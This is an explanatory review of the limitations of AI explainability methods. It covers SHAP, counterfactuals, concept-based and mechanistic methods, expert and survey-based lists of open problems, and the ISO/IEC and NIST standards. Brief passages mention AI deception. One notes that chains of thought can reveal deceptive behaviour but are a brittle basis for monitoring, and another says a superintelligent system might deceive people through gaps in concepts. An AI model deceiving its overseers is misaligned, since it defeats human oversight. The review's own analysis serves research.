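# Cataloguing and ranking the limitations of AI explainability

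## What explaining an AI system means, and how it can fall short

Explainability is the extent to which someone can tell a person why an AI system produced a given output. When a bank's model gives a loan application a low score, the applicant may want a reason, and the engineer who maintains the model may want to know whether it is relying on something irrelevant. They probably need different explanations. Research on methods for producing explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI, and researchers have never agreed on its vocabulary. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) observe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* that some researchers treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, while others distinguish sharply between them.

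Explainability methods have many shortcomings. Researchers, standards bodies and supervisors have each listed them, but few of the lists show which matter most. Ranking them requires some knowledge of how the methods work. It also requires deciding what counts as a shortcoming, because the lists include rather different kinds of things.

### Why a trained network has no readable rule

A programmer who writes a lending rule by hand, such as "refuse anyone who has missed more than three payments", produces a line of code that a colleague can read. Neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, are trained instead. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training, and the network then adjusts billions of weights until it masters the task. Each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit, or neuron, acts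 on another. No single weight corresponds to anything like the rule about missed payments.

The developer can print every weight and every intermediate value, so secrecy is not the problem for them. Sheh and Monteath (2018) write in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that such a printout could technically count as an account of the decision, but that for all but the most trivial problems nobody could understand or use it. The developer lacks a description of the model that is both accurate and short enough to understand.

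Examining a network neuron by neuron does not help much either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts how early work treated the single neuron as the natural unit of study, until researchers found that many neurons respond to several kinds of feature. The network may also solve its task in a way no person would think of. One small model learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Image models have recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

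One option is to use an interpretable model instead of such a network. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is designed to be simple enough for a person to follow its decision rule directly. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. According to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a simpler "explanation model" to approximate it. Much of the trouble with explainability arises because this explanation is separate from the model and can disagree with it. Sheh and Monteath add that any finite set of decisions fits indefinitely many explanations, just as many curves pass through the same few points. They also note that the person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell whether it came from the decision process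 or from an outside observer's reconstruction.

In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer interpretable models wherever feasible, but concede that many modern systems, including large language models, have no known version that is interpretable by design. For those systems, post-hoc methods are often the only option.

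### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. For an image the result is usually a heat map over the pixels, a saliency map; for a loan it is a short table with a figure beside each fact about the applicant. It is also what people mostly use: 70.6% of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed reported it. The best-known version is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, which borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it serves to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The share of input $i$ is

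$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any subset that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The square bracket is the change in that expected output when $i$ is also known. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in the expected output from learning $i$, taken over all orderings.

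A hypothetical loan model has two inputs, income and repayment record. It gives one applicant a score of 0.2 when neither input is known, 0.5 with only income, 0.3 with only the repayment record, and 0.9 with both.

| Order of learning | Change due to income | Change due to record |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Record first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
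| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Income gets 0.45 and the record gets 0.25, which add up to the 0.70 rise from the starting score. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only attributions that add up in this way and also meet two other conditions. Absent inputs get zero, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model increases that input's contribution or leaves it the same.

That attractive result guarantees less than it may seem to, because models that work differently can produce the same attributions. In the example, the two inputs together raise the score by 0.3 more than the sum of their separate effects (0.3 for income alone and 0.1 for the record alone), and the formula splits this joint effect equally between them. A second model that scores 0.65 on income alone, 0.45 on the record alone and 0.9 on both would have no joint effect, yet its attributions would also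 be 0.45 and 0.25. Someone who sees only those two numbers cannot tell the models apart. Also, most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software has to estimate $v(S)$ by filling the gaps. It commonly does this by assuming that the inputs are independent of each other, which is unlikely to hold for income and repayment record. With thirty inputs there are over a billion subsets, so the software also has to work from a sample of them.

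A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000, all else being equal. The lender can find such a counterfactual by changing the inputs and checking the score, without revealing how the model works. Wachter and colleagues want these explanations to help the affected person understand the decision, contest it or get a different one next time. Because several counterfactuals usually hold for one decision, they suggest looking for the smallest change that alters the outcome, though they acknowledge that it may not be the most helpful one, which depends largely on what the applicant can change. A counterfactual about the applicant's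 age, for example, may be accurate but not help them get a loan.

Concept-based methods explain a model in terms of ideas that people recognise, rather than raw inputs such as pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of whether an image model relies on stripes to recognise zebras. The analyst feeds the network pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets by the activity they cause in one layer. The direction at right angles to the dividing boundary represents "striped". The analyst then shifts the activity for each zebra picture slightly in that direction and measures the proportion of pictures whose zebra score rises. Random pictures would also yield a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores are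 inconsistent. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks with concepts built in from the start. These networks first predict concepts chosen by people and then use only those predictions to reach the final answer, so a user can correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations, to find how it produces its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues break its "reverse engineering" branch into three steps: take the network apart into components, propose what each one does, and test the proposal. Their standard is higher than explainability as defined above, because for them understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. OpenAI's work on sparse circuits produced about as good an explanation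 as one can get, though of a very simple behaviour. Its researchers trained language models with most weights forced to zero, then looked for the part of a model that determines whether a piece of text in Python, a programming language, should close with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit they found records which mark opened the text and copies it to the end, regardless of what comes in between. It still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they delete the circuit's few connections.

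Finally, a language model can write out its reasoning on the way to an answer, called a chain of thought. Reading it takes no special tools. OpenAI considers the chains of thought of current reasoning models informative about worrying behaviour such as deception, but calls relying on them fully a brittle strategy. The written reasoning is itself model output, and reading well does not establish that it records what determined the answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues commend several studies for testing whether it does, but say they do not cite them as evidence that such explanations are generally faithful.

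### Limitations, open problems, harms and proved limits

The manifesto by Longo and colleagues contains 27 problems. They include the sensitivity of attribution methods to their settings, the lack of good ways to explain generative models, and a whole category on mitigating the negative impact of XAI. All of these deserve attention, but they are different kinds of problem. A single ranking would compare a defect in existing methods with a research programme, and both with harm caused by XAI.

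A limitation of a method is a defect in what it currently delivers to its users, and one can at least look for a way to repair it. For example, concept bottleneck models are trained so that each internal component can predict its concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that this training does not prevent a component from encoding other information too, and in the worst case it could encode the entire input. A doctor who corrects the concept "bone spur" in such a model might then unknowingly alter other things along with it. The paper proposes adding a training term that penalises a component for holding information its concept does not account for.

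An open research problem is something that nobody yet knows how to do. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the paper on OpenAI's sparse models, reports that sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable, and that keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains a challenge. This unsolved problem does not leave any bank or hospital worse off today. Often an open problem is a limitation restated as a research goal. For example, "current methods account for only part of a large model" and "find a method that accounts for all of it" describe the same problem, so a list that includes both counts it twice.

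Harms are what happens to people as a result of a limitation. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that the model rejected her because of her income, when the real reason was her postcode. She spends a year raising her income, and the model rejects her again. Here the limitation is that the explanation misdescribes the model, and the harm is the lost year. The same defect in a film recommender would do almost no harm, so the size of a harm depends on both the method and where people use it. This is a reason to record harms as consequences of a limitation, as the catalogue of ten limitations does, rather than as separate entries.

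Some limits have been proved for every method with certain properties, including methods not yet invented. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves one for attribution methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the change in output, as 0.45 and 0.25 did above. Linear means that if one model's output is the sum of two others', its attributions are the sums of theirs. For moderately rich classes of model, a condition that neural networks easily meet, any such method can fail to do better than random guessing when used to infer how the model behaves. SHAP is one of these methods. The two loan models with identical attributions are a simplified example of the same problem. Tuning the method cannot remove the problem, so one has to give up one of the properties or investigate a narrower question, for instance by changing the income and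 running the model again.

The theorem establishes only that the failure is possible across a wide class of models. How often it occurs in a given bank or clinic is a question for experiments. A proof is therefore the firmest evidence that a limitation exists, but it doesn't establish how important the limitation is. It also matters how well other researchers have examined the proof. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, while *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is a more recent preprint. The preprint claims that when inputs are collinear, so that they carry much the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument rests on the observation that different models may fit the data about equally well and yet rank the inputs differently. A computer has checked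 the formal proof, which makes a slip in the logic unlikely, but the check can't show whether practitioners mean the same things by "faithful" and "stable" as the preprint does.

### Who would use a ranking

Research funders have the most obvious use for a ranking of explainability's limitations. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of a funder, Schmidt Sciences. A funder with a fixed budget has to choose among the problems in such a review, so it will want to know how much solving each one would matter and how likely funding is to produce a solution.

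Developers have to pick a method and decide which of its failures to guard against, and at present they seem to have little guidance. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% of respondents cited ease of implementation or good documentation as a reason for their choice, 47.1% cited popularity, and 29.4% cited rigorous research. 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of their explanations. These figures are rough, since the survey had only 34 respondents. A ranking of these failures would at least give developers an order in which to check for them.

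Auditors have to decide which explanations to accept as evidence. Sheh and Monteath argue that forensic and compliance work needs explanations drawn from the decision process itself, while the owner of a service robot that took an odd route may accept any plausible account that fits the robot's behavior. Regulators have to decide what will satisfy a legal duty to explain, and where to require an interpretable model or direct testing instead.

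These users would not all want the same ranking. A funder might put a proved limit near the bottom, since funding more research cannot remove it, while an auditor might put it first, because it identifies a class of explanations that cannot by themselves support a finding.

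## How researchers have compiled lists of open problems

Ranking the limitations of explainability requires a list of them, and researchers have compiled lists in several ways. Some groups of experts listed the problems they considered unsolved. Other researchers counted what published papers do and fail to do, or asked people who use explanation methods what goes wrong. Each approach tends to find some limitations and overlook others, so anyone who borrows from a list should know how it was compiled. None of the lists below ranks its items by importance, although two come close by arguing that some problems cause others.

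### Lists written by experts

The broadest list is the manifesto by Longo and colleagues. Its 19 authors worked together to combine perspectives from fields including computer science, philosophy and psychology. They give no rule for what counted as a problem and report no vote. Their 27 problems fall into nine categories of two to four problems each. Two categories cover explaining new types of AI and improving existing explanation methods. Two more cover evaluation and the unclear use of terms. Another three are about making explanations understandable, covering several aspects of a system at once, and adjusting explanations to different people, domains and goals. The last two cover the harm that explanations can do and their wider effects on society.

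The journal version, which Longo and colleagues published in 2024, lists 28 problems. The new one is how to explain a model that several computers train together, each on its own data. Such an explanation must not reveal private data, and because the computers update the shared model at different times, it is hard to trace what each contributed. The preprint lists concept-based methods as a new type of AI that does not yet have good explanation methods, while the article, under a nearly identical heading, lists them among the explanation methods that need improving. The article also swaps the order of two pairs of categories, which suggests that the numbering does not indicate priority.

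The article's closing summary does not match its body. In the body, the category on negative effects starts with explanations that fail to support people's decisions. The summary replaces this entry with "adjust explanations to different stakeholders", which belongs to another category. Anyone who copies the list from the summary would record one problem twice and miss one of the most useful entries. That entry distinguishes between correct advice that users reject because the explanation is unclear or irrelevant, and wrong advice that they accept because the explanation is persuasive.

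Several of the 28 problems are not limitations of any method. Two are tasks that explainability might help with: finding which training examples influenced an AI-generated picture, and confirming that a model no longer relies on someone's data after they have asked to be forgotten. Another is that researchers from different disciplines find it hard to work together, partly because there are too many publications to keep up with. Some problems also overlap. For example, goals and people are separate entries, though Longo and colleagues doubt that anyone can adjust explanations to different goals without considering the people who have those goals.

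The strength of the evidence also varies widely between entries. One entry says that SHAP's results can change when the analyst changes the range over which the inputs vary, which anyone with the software can check. Another entry on the same list says that a superintelligent system might deceive people by exploiting the gap between its concepts and theirs. This may be important, but nobody can measure it today. Both entries get much the same treatment, so readers have to judge the strength of the evidence for themselves.

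The "solution ideas" attached to each problem need similar caution. One problem, for example, is that user studies often have few participants, who do not represent the general population. Longo and colleagues suggest adding virtual participants, AI systems that play the part of users. These might help in planning a study. But their performance is informative about real users only if someone has compared the two, which requires the kind of study they were supposed to supplement.

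The review by Sharkey and colleagues came out of a similar process, though it covers only mechanistic interpretability. About 30 researchers from 18 organisations contributed, and Apollo Research combined their views into one text. The problems fall into three groups. Some concern how to improve the methods, both conceptually and practically, and others concern how to apply them to particular goals. The rest are both social and technical, and concern how society and the research affect each other. An accompanying note warns that the review does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author. Such lists are also less useful to anyone who wants a ranking. If 25 of 30 contributors considered one problem urgent and three considered another urgent, both would appear in the combined text, and the reader could not tell which had more support.

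Other expert lists differ mainly in scope. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists ten challenges, most of which concern building models that people can follow in the first place. They include finding small decision trees that are as accurate as possible, and exploring the many different models that fit the same data about equally well. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 challenges, only one of which is about tools for interpreting or explaining the models. Because the lists differ so much in scope, the number of lists a problem appears on is a poor guide to its importance.

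### Counting what papers do

To supplement expert opinion with figures, Moshkovitz and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three large machine-learning conferences, for "explainability", "interpretability" and the matching adjectives. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each paper was mainly about explainability, which left 617 papers. They give the period as 2023 to 2024, though their breakdown by conference also includes ICLR 2025. Gemini answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, such as whether it claimed to include a user study. They did not ask Gemini whether the claims were true or the methods sound, because they do not think language models can judge that yet.

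According to these answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method. Only 11% gave a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve, although about 20% emphasised theory. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation matches what the model does. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers have worked in the wrong order, building methods before deciding what they are for and how to tell whether they work.

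To check the figures, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand, each about one paper, and agreed with Gemini on 22 of them (88%). Gemini gave over 12,000 answers, so the check covers about 0.2% of them. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

This uncertainty matters most for the small percentages. If Gemini got 12% of its answers wrong on every question, it would report a user study in 12% of papers even if none contained one, slightly more than the 11% it did report. The 77% reported for new methods is less affected, since the true share would be about 86% on the same assumption. The error rate probably varies from question to question, and a user study is presumably easy to spot, but a single check across all 20 questions cannot show which answers are reliable.

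Gemini classed about half of the papers in the sample as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations. The 77% therefore doesn't measure how many papers propose new post-hoc methods, which are the main subject of the criticism.

Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated the count on 2025 papers from two neighbouring fields, 79 from a computer-vision conference and 108 from a language-processing conference. Most papers again presented new methods (77% in vision and 66% in language). Formal definitions were even rarer than before (0% and 4%), while user studies were somewhat more common (19% and 20%). Neither count includes conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers run user studies more often, so the figures are good evidence about machine-learning research but not about research on explanations as a whole.

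### Asking people who use the methods

The same researchers also surveyed 43 people with direct experience of explainability methods, each of whom described a recent project. Nine of them had used only interpretable models, so questions about choosing and checking a post-hoc method did not really apply to them. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore left them out of the main results, which cover the remaining 34 people. Of those 34, nine had used both interpretable models and post-hoc methods.

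The share who did not know how to check the quality of their explanations is similar in both samples, at 44.1% of the 34 and 41.9% of all 43. The choice of sample affects satisfaction more, because 44.1% of the 34 said the method had helped significantly with their goals, compared with seven of the nine people who used only interpretable models. Nine people are too few to establish that interpretable models are more helpful to their users.

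To check their explanations, 44.1% of respondents compared them with what experts in the subject already knew, 38.2% ran sanity checks, 35.3% used a quantitative metric and 11.8% ran a user study. Another 23.5% did no check, and most of these assumed that the explanations were correct because they matched what they expected.

Comparing explanations with expert knowledge may be a less reliable check than it seems, because experts can confuse whether the model reasons well with whether the explanation describes it correctly. Suppose that a model detects pneumonia partly from a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A doctor would find a faithful explanation strange because it would highlight the label, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the lungs would look right.

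Only three of the 34 respondents (8.8%) named compliance with regulations as a goal. This doesn't mean that regulation matters little to explainability, since 24 of the respondents worked in universities, six in industry and none for a government agency. Compliance staff at banks would probably answer very differently.

The survey also suggests that researchers and users pay attention to different methods. Most respondents used feature attribution, but it is the main subject of only 18% of the papers in the literature count. Only 11.8% of respondents used mechanistic interpretability, which is the main subject of 19% of the papers. Those who used feature attribution agreed little on which version to use, with 24 mentions spread over 16 techniques. Of the 34 respondents, 23.5% said they had not known which method to choose, and 26.5% said they had not known how to choose its settings.

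Nevertheless, 76.5% of respondents said that the method had helped moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

### Four challenges and the objections to them

Moshkovitz and colleagues derive four challenges from the two studies and regard the lack of definitions as the main one. Researchers do not agree on what counts as an explanation, or even on what a feature attribution should measure. The settings of many methods have no clear meaning either. LIME, for instance, explains one decision by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs. The user chooses how similar the inputs must be, but it is unclear what aspect of the explanation this choice is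 supposed to control.

The next challenge is to specify which properties an explanation should have. Faithfulness is usually necessary, but researchers test it in different ways, which can give conflicting results. For a saliency map, they may scramble the model's weights and see whether the map changes, alter the highlighted pixels and see whether the output changes, or retrain the model without those pixels. Even a faithful map may not be enough, because it may correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist had already found in a breast scan without giving any information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

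Evaluation is the third challenge. Many papers report automated scores, but researchers rarely check whether a higher score means that people do better at a real task. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose first testing whether a score predicts people's performance on a particular task. If it does, the score could replace some, but not all, of the costly user studies.

The last challenge is connecting explanations to action. A developer who learns that a model relies on something irrelevant can retrain it, while a doctor who learns the same thing usually cannot. Most methods do not specify what the recipient is able or allowed to change.

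This order reflects logical dependence, since a test needs a property to test for, and the choice of property depends on the purpose of the explanation. It is therefore closer to a ranking than anything in the manifesto, although the problem that others depend on is not necessarily the most severe. The data support putting definitions first only indirectly. They show that definitions are rare in papers, but not that this causes the trouble practitioners report. None of the survey's prepared answers about difficulties mentioned definitions, so respondents could not easily confirm or reject the diagnosis.

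Moshkovitz and colleagues also discuss objections to their own position. One is that many existing methods are so misleading that building foundations on them would waste effort, and it would be better to discard them and try something else. They answer that foundations need not consist of theorems about existing methods. They have in mind a set of goals and tests that could also apply to methods nobody has invented yet. This seems right, and it removes most of the disagreement.

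Other critics may prefer quick empirical work because it can help practitioners now, while foundational work could take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues have a weaker reply to this objection. They say that good principles could save more effort in the long run, but they do not show that this has happened in explainability. Most of their respondents reported that existing methods had helped them, though the two reasons for caution also apply to that result.

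A more interesting objection is that explainability may develop as deep learning did. In deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks, researchers found methods that worked long before they had a theory of why. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that anyone could see whether a new deep learning method predicted more accurately. Explainability has no such signal of progress, they argue, so continuing to invent methods will probably add to the confusion. This is a strong reply, but it partly undermines the priority they give to definitions, because deep learning researchers had shared tests and made progress without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. If the comparison holds, evaluation should perhaps come first.

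### Sorting flaws into symptoms and causes

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) concludes, more radically, that the field needs a new paradigm and that further attempts to reform it might make the confusion worse. Its nearly 50 authors, from universities and technology companies, examine 13 flaws, which they sort into symptoms and root causes. The four symptoms include a gap between explanation and trust, and the mental overload that explanations can produce. The root causes are two paradoxes, two conceptual confusions and five false assumptions. (The introduction counts eight root causes, but these add up to nine, which fits the total of 13.)

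Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI as using a second, approximate model, or a measure of how important each variable is, to explain a black box. They reason that if the second model matched the black box completely, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining. Any explanation of a real black box must therefore be unfaithful, or at least nobody can know whether it is faithful. If so, unfaithfulness would follow from the definition, and better methods could not remove it.

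The argument has some force against explanations said to reproduce a whole model, but much less against narrower ones. A counterfactual such as the one about an income of £45,000 is a single claim, which the lender can check by running the model. It can be exactly right even if the rest of the model remains unreadable. Afroogh and colleagues define faithfulness and completeness separately, and by their definitions the counterfactual seems incomplete rather than unfaithful.

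The conclusion is also narrower than the call for a new paradigm suggests. Afroogh and colleagues consider only post-hoc explanations whose main purpose is to build users' trust, a purpose they take from the research programme that DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, launched in 2016. They leave out interpretable models and treat debugging as a secondary benefit. Yet 52.9% of the 34 practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues used explanations to debug or improve a model, nearly as many as the 58.8% who wanted to enhance trust. Much of that use would be unaffected if explanations failed to build trust.

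Some of the evidence that Afroogh and colleagues cite could equally well support reform. One example is Hoffman's study of 34 explainable systems from 2019 to 2021, which sorted the explanations into seven types and found that most of the systems gave users little help in making sense of the AI. The most helpful type, which let users interact with the system and adapt it, was also the least used. These findings support building more interactive explanations more directly than they support abandoning the field.

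Afroogh and colleagues propose four lines of work to replace explainable AI. The most developed is to have qualified experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the system if it performs well. The other three are a scientific theory of what AI systems can be said to know, systems tailored to particular groups of users, and technical study of models that makes no claims about the outside world. Certification could show that a lender's model predicts defaults accurately, but it would not give a rejected applicant a reason for the decision, so it can't replace every use of an explanation.

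The two position papers agree that researchers in the field lack shared aims and tests, but disagree about whether anyone can supply them. Stating a precise purpose for a post-hoc explanation, then testing whether people achieve it better with the explanation than without it, would be a good way to settle the matter. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose roughly this in a checklist that requires a clear definition, a claim that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete application, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. They cite papers that meet each requirement, but acknowledge that perhaps no single paper meets all five. Until several do, it is too early to call for a new paradigm or to be confident that reform will work.

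### What each way of making a list misses

The three ways of making a list can give very different impressions of the same limitation. The table compares the 2024 manifesto with the two studies by Moshkovitz and colleagues.

| Limitation | Expert synthesis | Literature count | Practitioner survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation misdescribes the model | No clear criteria for when an explanation is wrong | 56% of papers claim to test faithfulness | 23.5% did not check correctness |
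| People decide no better with the explanation | A persuasive explanation can lead users to accept wrong advice | 11% of papers claim a user study | 76.5% say the method helped moderately or significantly |
| The explanation does not suit its recipient | Different people need different explanations | No question on this | 44.1% found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users |

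The entries on human decisions concern different things, so the experts' warnings of harm don't contradict the satisfaction that most users report. The experts describe harm that can happen, the count shows how rarely machine-learning researchers test for it, and the survey records whether people felt that a method had helped their project. Someone persuaded by a wrong explanation will probably still report that it was helpful.

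Practitioner surveys are good at finding problems that users notice, such as confusing settings or results that are hard to present. Their main weakness is that they tend to miss failures that users can't easily see, and an unfaithful explanation is often one of these. They also tend to miss people who receive explanations without choosing them. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners, so their survey would not have included a loan applicant who had received a useless explanation.

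Counting papers can show which problems are neglected, something neither experts nor users see clearly. But the count depends on the questions someone chose to ask, and it measures research effort rather than need. If 18% of papers are about feature attribution, that could mean that its problems are severe, that they are easy to publish on, or that researchers have largely moved on to other methods. The count also misses failures that appear only when a bank or hospital uses the method, unless someone has published a paper about them.

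Experts can include rare, hidden and future problems, which makes their lists the best starting point for a catalogue. These lists usually omit how often a problem occurs and how many contributors thought it mattered. They also grow easily, because adding an item takes little effort and removing one may offend whoever proposed it. The manifesto's second version added one problem and removed none.

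Using all three kinds of list fills some of these gaps, since a problem that users cannot see may still be obvious to an expert. But most of the people behind the lists are academic researchers, who can often look inside the models they study. An auditor may not be allowed to see the model at all, a problem that was missing from both the 20 questions about papers and the survey's prepared answers about difficulties. Standards bodies have more reason to consider it, because they write for organisations that buy, run and inspect AI systems.

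## What standards bodies list

Standards bodies count auditors and regulators among the people who need explanations, so their documents pay more attention to who receives an explanation, and what that person can do with it, than most research lists do. Few of these documents set out to list limitations. They mostly describe methods or state what a good explanation would do, and readers have to infer the limitations by considering what happens when an explanation falls short.

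### How a committee produces a standard

ISO and IEC are international standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. These members help draft standards through technical committees, and a joint subcommittee, SC 42, handles AI. Experts draft a text, national bodies comment and vote on it, and the committee revises it until enough of them agree. The published text reflects what the members could accept, which may be less than the evidence supports.

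ISO and IEC publish several types of document. A full international standard needs the widest agreement. A technical specification is for a subject that is still developing, or one on which they expect agreement later. A technical report only gives information. TS 6254, the main document on explainability, is a technical specification, but it is easy to mistake for a full standard because ISO's online catalogue gives its status as "international standard published", the name of the final stage in the process (ISO/IEC, 2025).

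A harmonised European standard has a legal role that none of these documents has by itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) develop such standards at the Commission's request, to translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A company that follows TS 6254 gets no such presumption, although the document's introduction offers guidance on complying with regulation.

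European standards normally go through an enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment, and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary shortcut for AI standards. If the enquiry is positive, the committee can skip the vote and publish, leaving any comments for the next version. The first published version of a standard could therefore fail to address a sound objection about explainability, even if the committee agrees with it.

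### ISO/IEC TS 6254

SC 42 published TS 6254 in September 2025, about ten months after its target date, and INCITS (2026), a US standards body, has adopted the same text. The full document costs 204 Swiss francs. Free samples contain the table of contents, the definitions, the overview and the start of the clause on stakeholders. The samples show only headings for the clauses on methods and the annex on limitations, and the most detailed annex headings come from a March 2025 draft.

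ISO/IEC define explainability as a property of an AI system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. This covers what people work out by observing the system as well as what they are told about why it produced an output. It excludes transparency, which ISO/IEC define as communicating appropriate information about a system, such as its data sources and known limitations.

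The document is mainly a guide to matching methods with needs. It covers ten groups of stakeholders, from developers and data providers to auditors and the people a system makes decisions about. It also covers eight stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. Another clause describes the properties an explanation may need, such as how complete it is and how much expertise its audience has. The longest clause describes the methods.

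In one TS 6254 scenario, a doctor may overrule a diagnosis tool because its diagnosis is atypical. The tool's developer would start from the doctor's objective, which is to decide whether to rely on the diagnosis, and from the stage, which is operation. The explanation therefore has to cover a single decision and be usable during a consultation by a doctor who is not an AI expert. The developer would then look for a method that meets these requirements, perhaps one that explains a single prediction post hoc, and check its technical constraints. An auditor examining the same tool before release would start from a different objective and could choose a different method.

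TS 6254 also separates two meanings of "black box", a term that research lists often use for both. A closed box is a system that gives access only to its outputs, while an opaque box is one that a person cannot understand even with access to its contents. A hospital that rents a simple decision tree through an online service has a closed box, even though the tree would be easy to understand if the hospital could see it. A large neural network is opaque even to a researcher who has downloaded it. A contract or a law can open a closed box, but only a better method or a simpler model can help with an opaque one.

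The document is much less strict about whether an explanation has to be true of the model. It defines an explanation as expressing either a rationale, which identifies what affected the system's decision, or a justification, which identifies something sufficient to reach the same decision, whether or not the system used it. If a model rejects a loan applicant because of her postcode, a lender that cites her income instead would seem to meet this definition, provided her income was low enough to justify a rejection.

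The clause on stakeholders gives a reason for some of this freedom. An output often depends on several influential paths from the input, and an explanation for an end user can focus on the ones the user controls. It may therefore favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is sensible if the reason given is one of several that really influenced the decision, but the definition of a justification doesn't require that.

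TS 6254 defines one kind of accuracy, "behavioural accuracy", as how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. An explanation can score well on this and still describe the wrong process, because different rules can produce the same decisions. For example, if the applicants with low incomes are exactly those from one postcode, a rule about income and a rule about postcodes would reject the same people.

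The annex called "Concerns and limitations" comes closest to a list of shortcomings. In the draft of March 2025, ISO/IEC divide it into four groups:

- cognitive biases, including confirmation bias, over-interpretation and misinterpretation
- excessive persuasion
- security and privacy
- the communication of explanations, including ease of use and information overload

The final annex fills the same four pages as the draft annex, so its contents are probably similar. The clause on methods is about 25 pages long.

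Most of the headings in this annex concern how people receive and use explanations. These are real problems, and researchers who build methods tend to neglect them. But no heading is about explanations that misdescribe the model or change when they should not. The text beneath the headings, or the descriptions of individual methods, may also cover these technical failures. Even then, someone who used the annex as a checklist would look mainly for problems with the audience and the display.

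### The four principles from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency, published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021; NISTIR 8312), which sets out four properties that an explainable system should have. The report is not a formal standard, though NIST held a public workshop and invited comments on a draft. It discusses the risks that arise when a system does not meet the principles, so the principles are easy to turn into a list of limitations.

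| Principle | What it requires | Limitation exposed when a system does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | People have nothing to check or contest, as when a vendor withholds the model and its documentation |
| Meaningful | The intended recipient understands the explanation | The explanation suits the wrong audience, who may ignore it or not recognise it as an explanation |
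| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process | The explanation is unfaithful, so people misunderstand how the system reached its output |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough | The system gives an answer that nobody should rely on, and an explanation may make it look sound |

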